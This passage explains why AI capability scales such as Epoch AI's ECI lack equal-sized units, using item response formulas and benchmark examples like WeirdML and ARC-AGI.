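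Even if a general ability exists, a rise from 130 to 140 on the scale may not be as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no measure like the Celsius scale, on which each extra degree is the same amount of heat. Benchmark percentages don't solve this, because someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the size of each step.

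The item response formula shows why. If *x* = exp(ability) and *k* = exp(difficulty), the same formula becomes

P(correct) = *x*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *k*^*a*)

Three models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 have *x* values of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Progress looks steady on the ability scale and accelerates on the *x* scale, but both scales predict the same answers. No test result can show which scale is right, so a straight line on a chart of ability scores is weak evidence that progress is steady.

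A step in ECI has a definite meaning on any one benchmark. Five points multiply the odds of success by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI acknowledges that an ECI value is abstract on its own, and publishes a chart that converts it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

A percentage on a fixed set of factual questions has a more natural unit, because each point is the same number of questions. But the two scales can make the same progress look very different. On a 1,000-question test with a slope of 0.1, going from 60% to 65% or from 90% to 95% means 50 more right answers in each case. By the ECI formula, the first gain takes about 2 points of ability and the second about 7.5.
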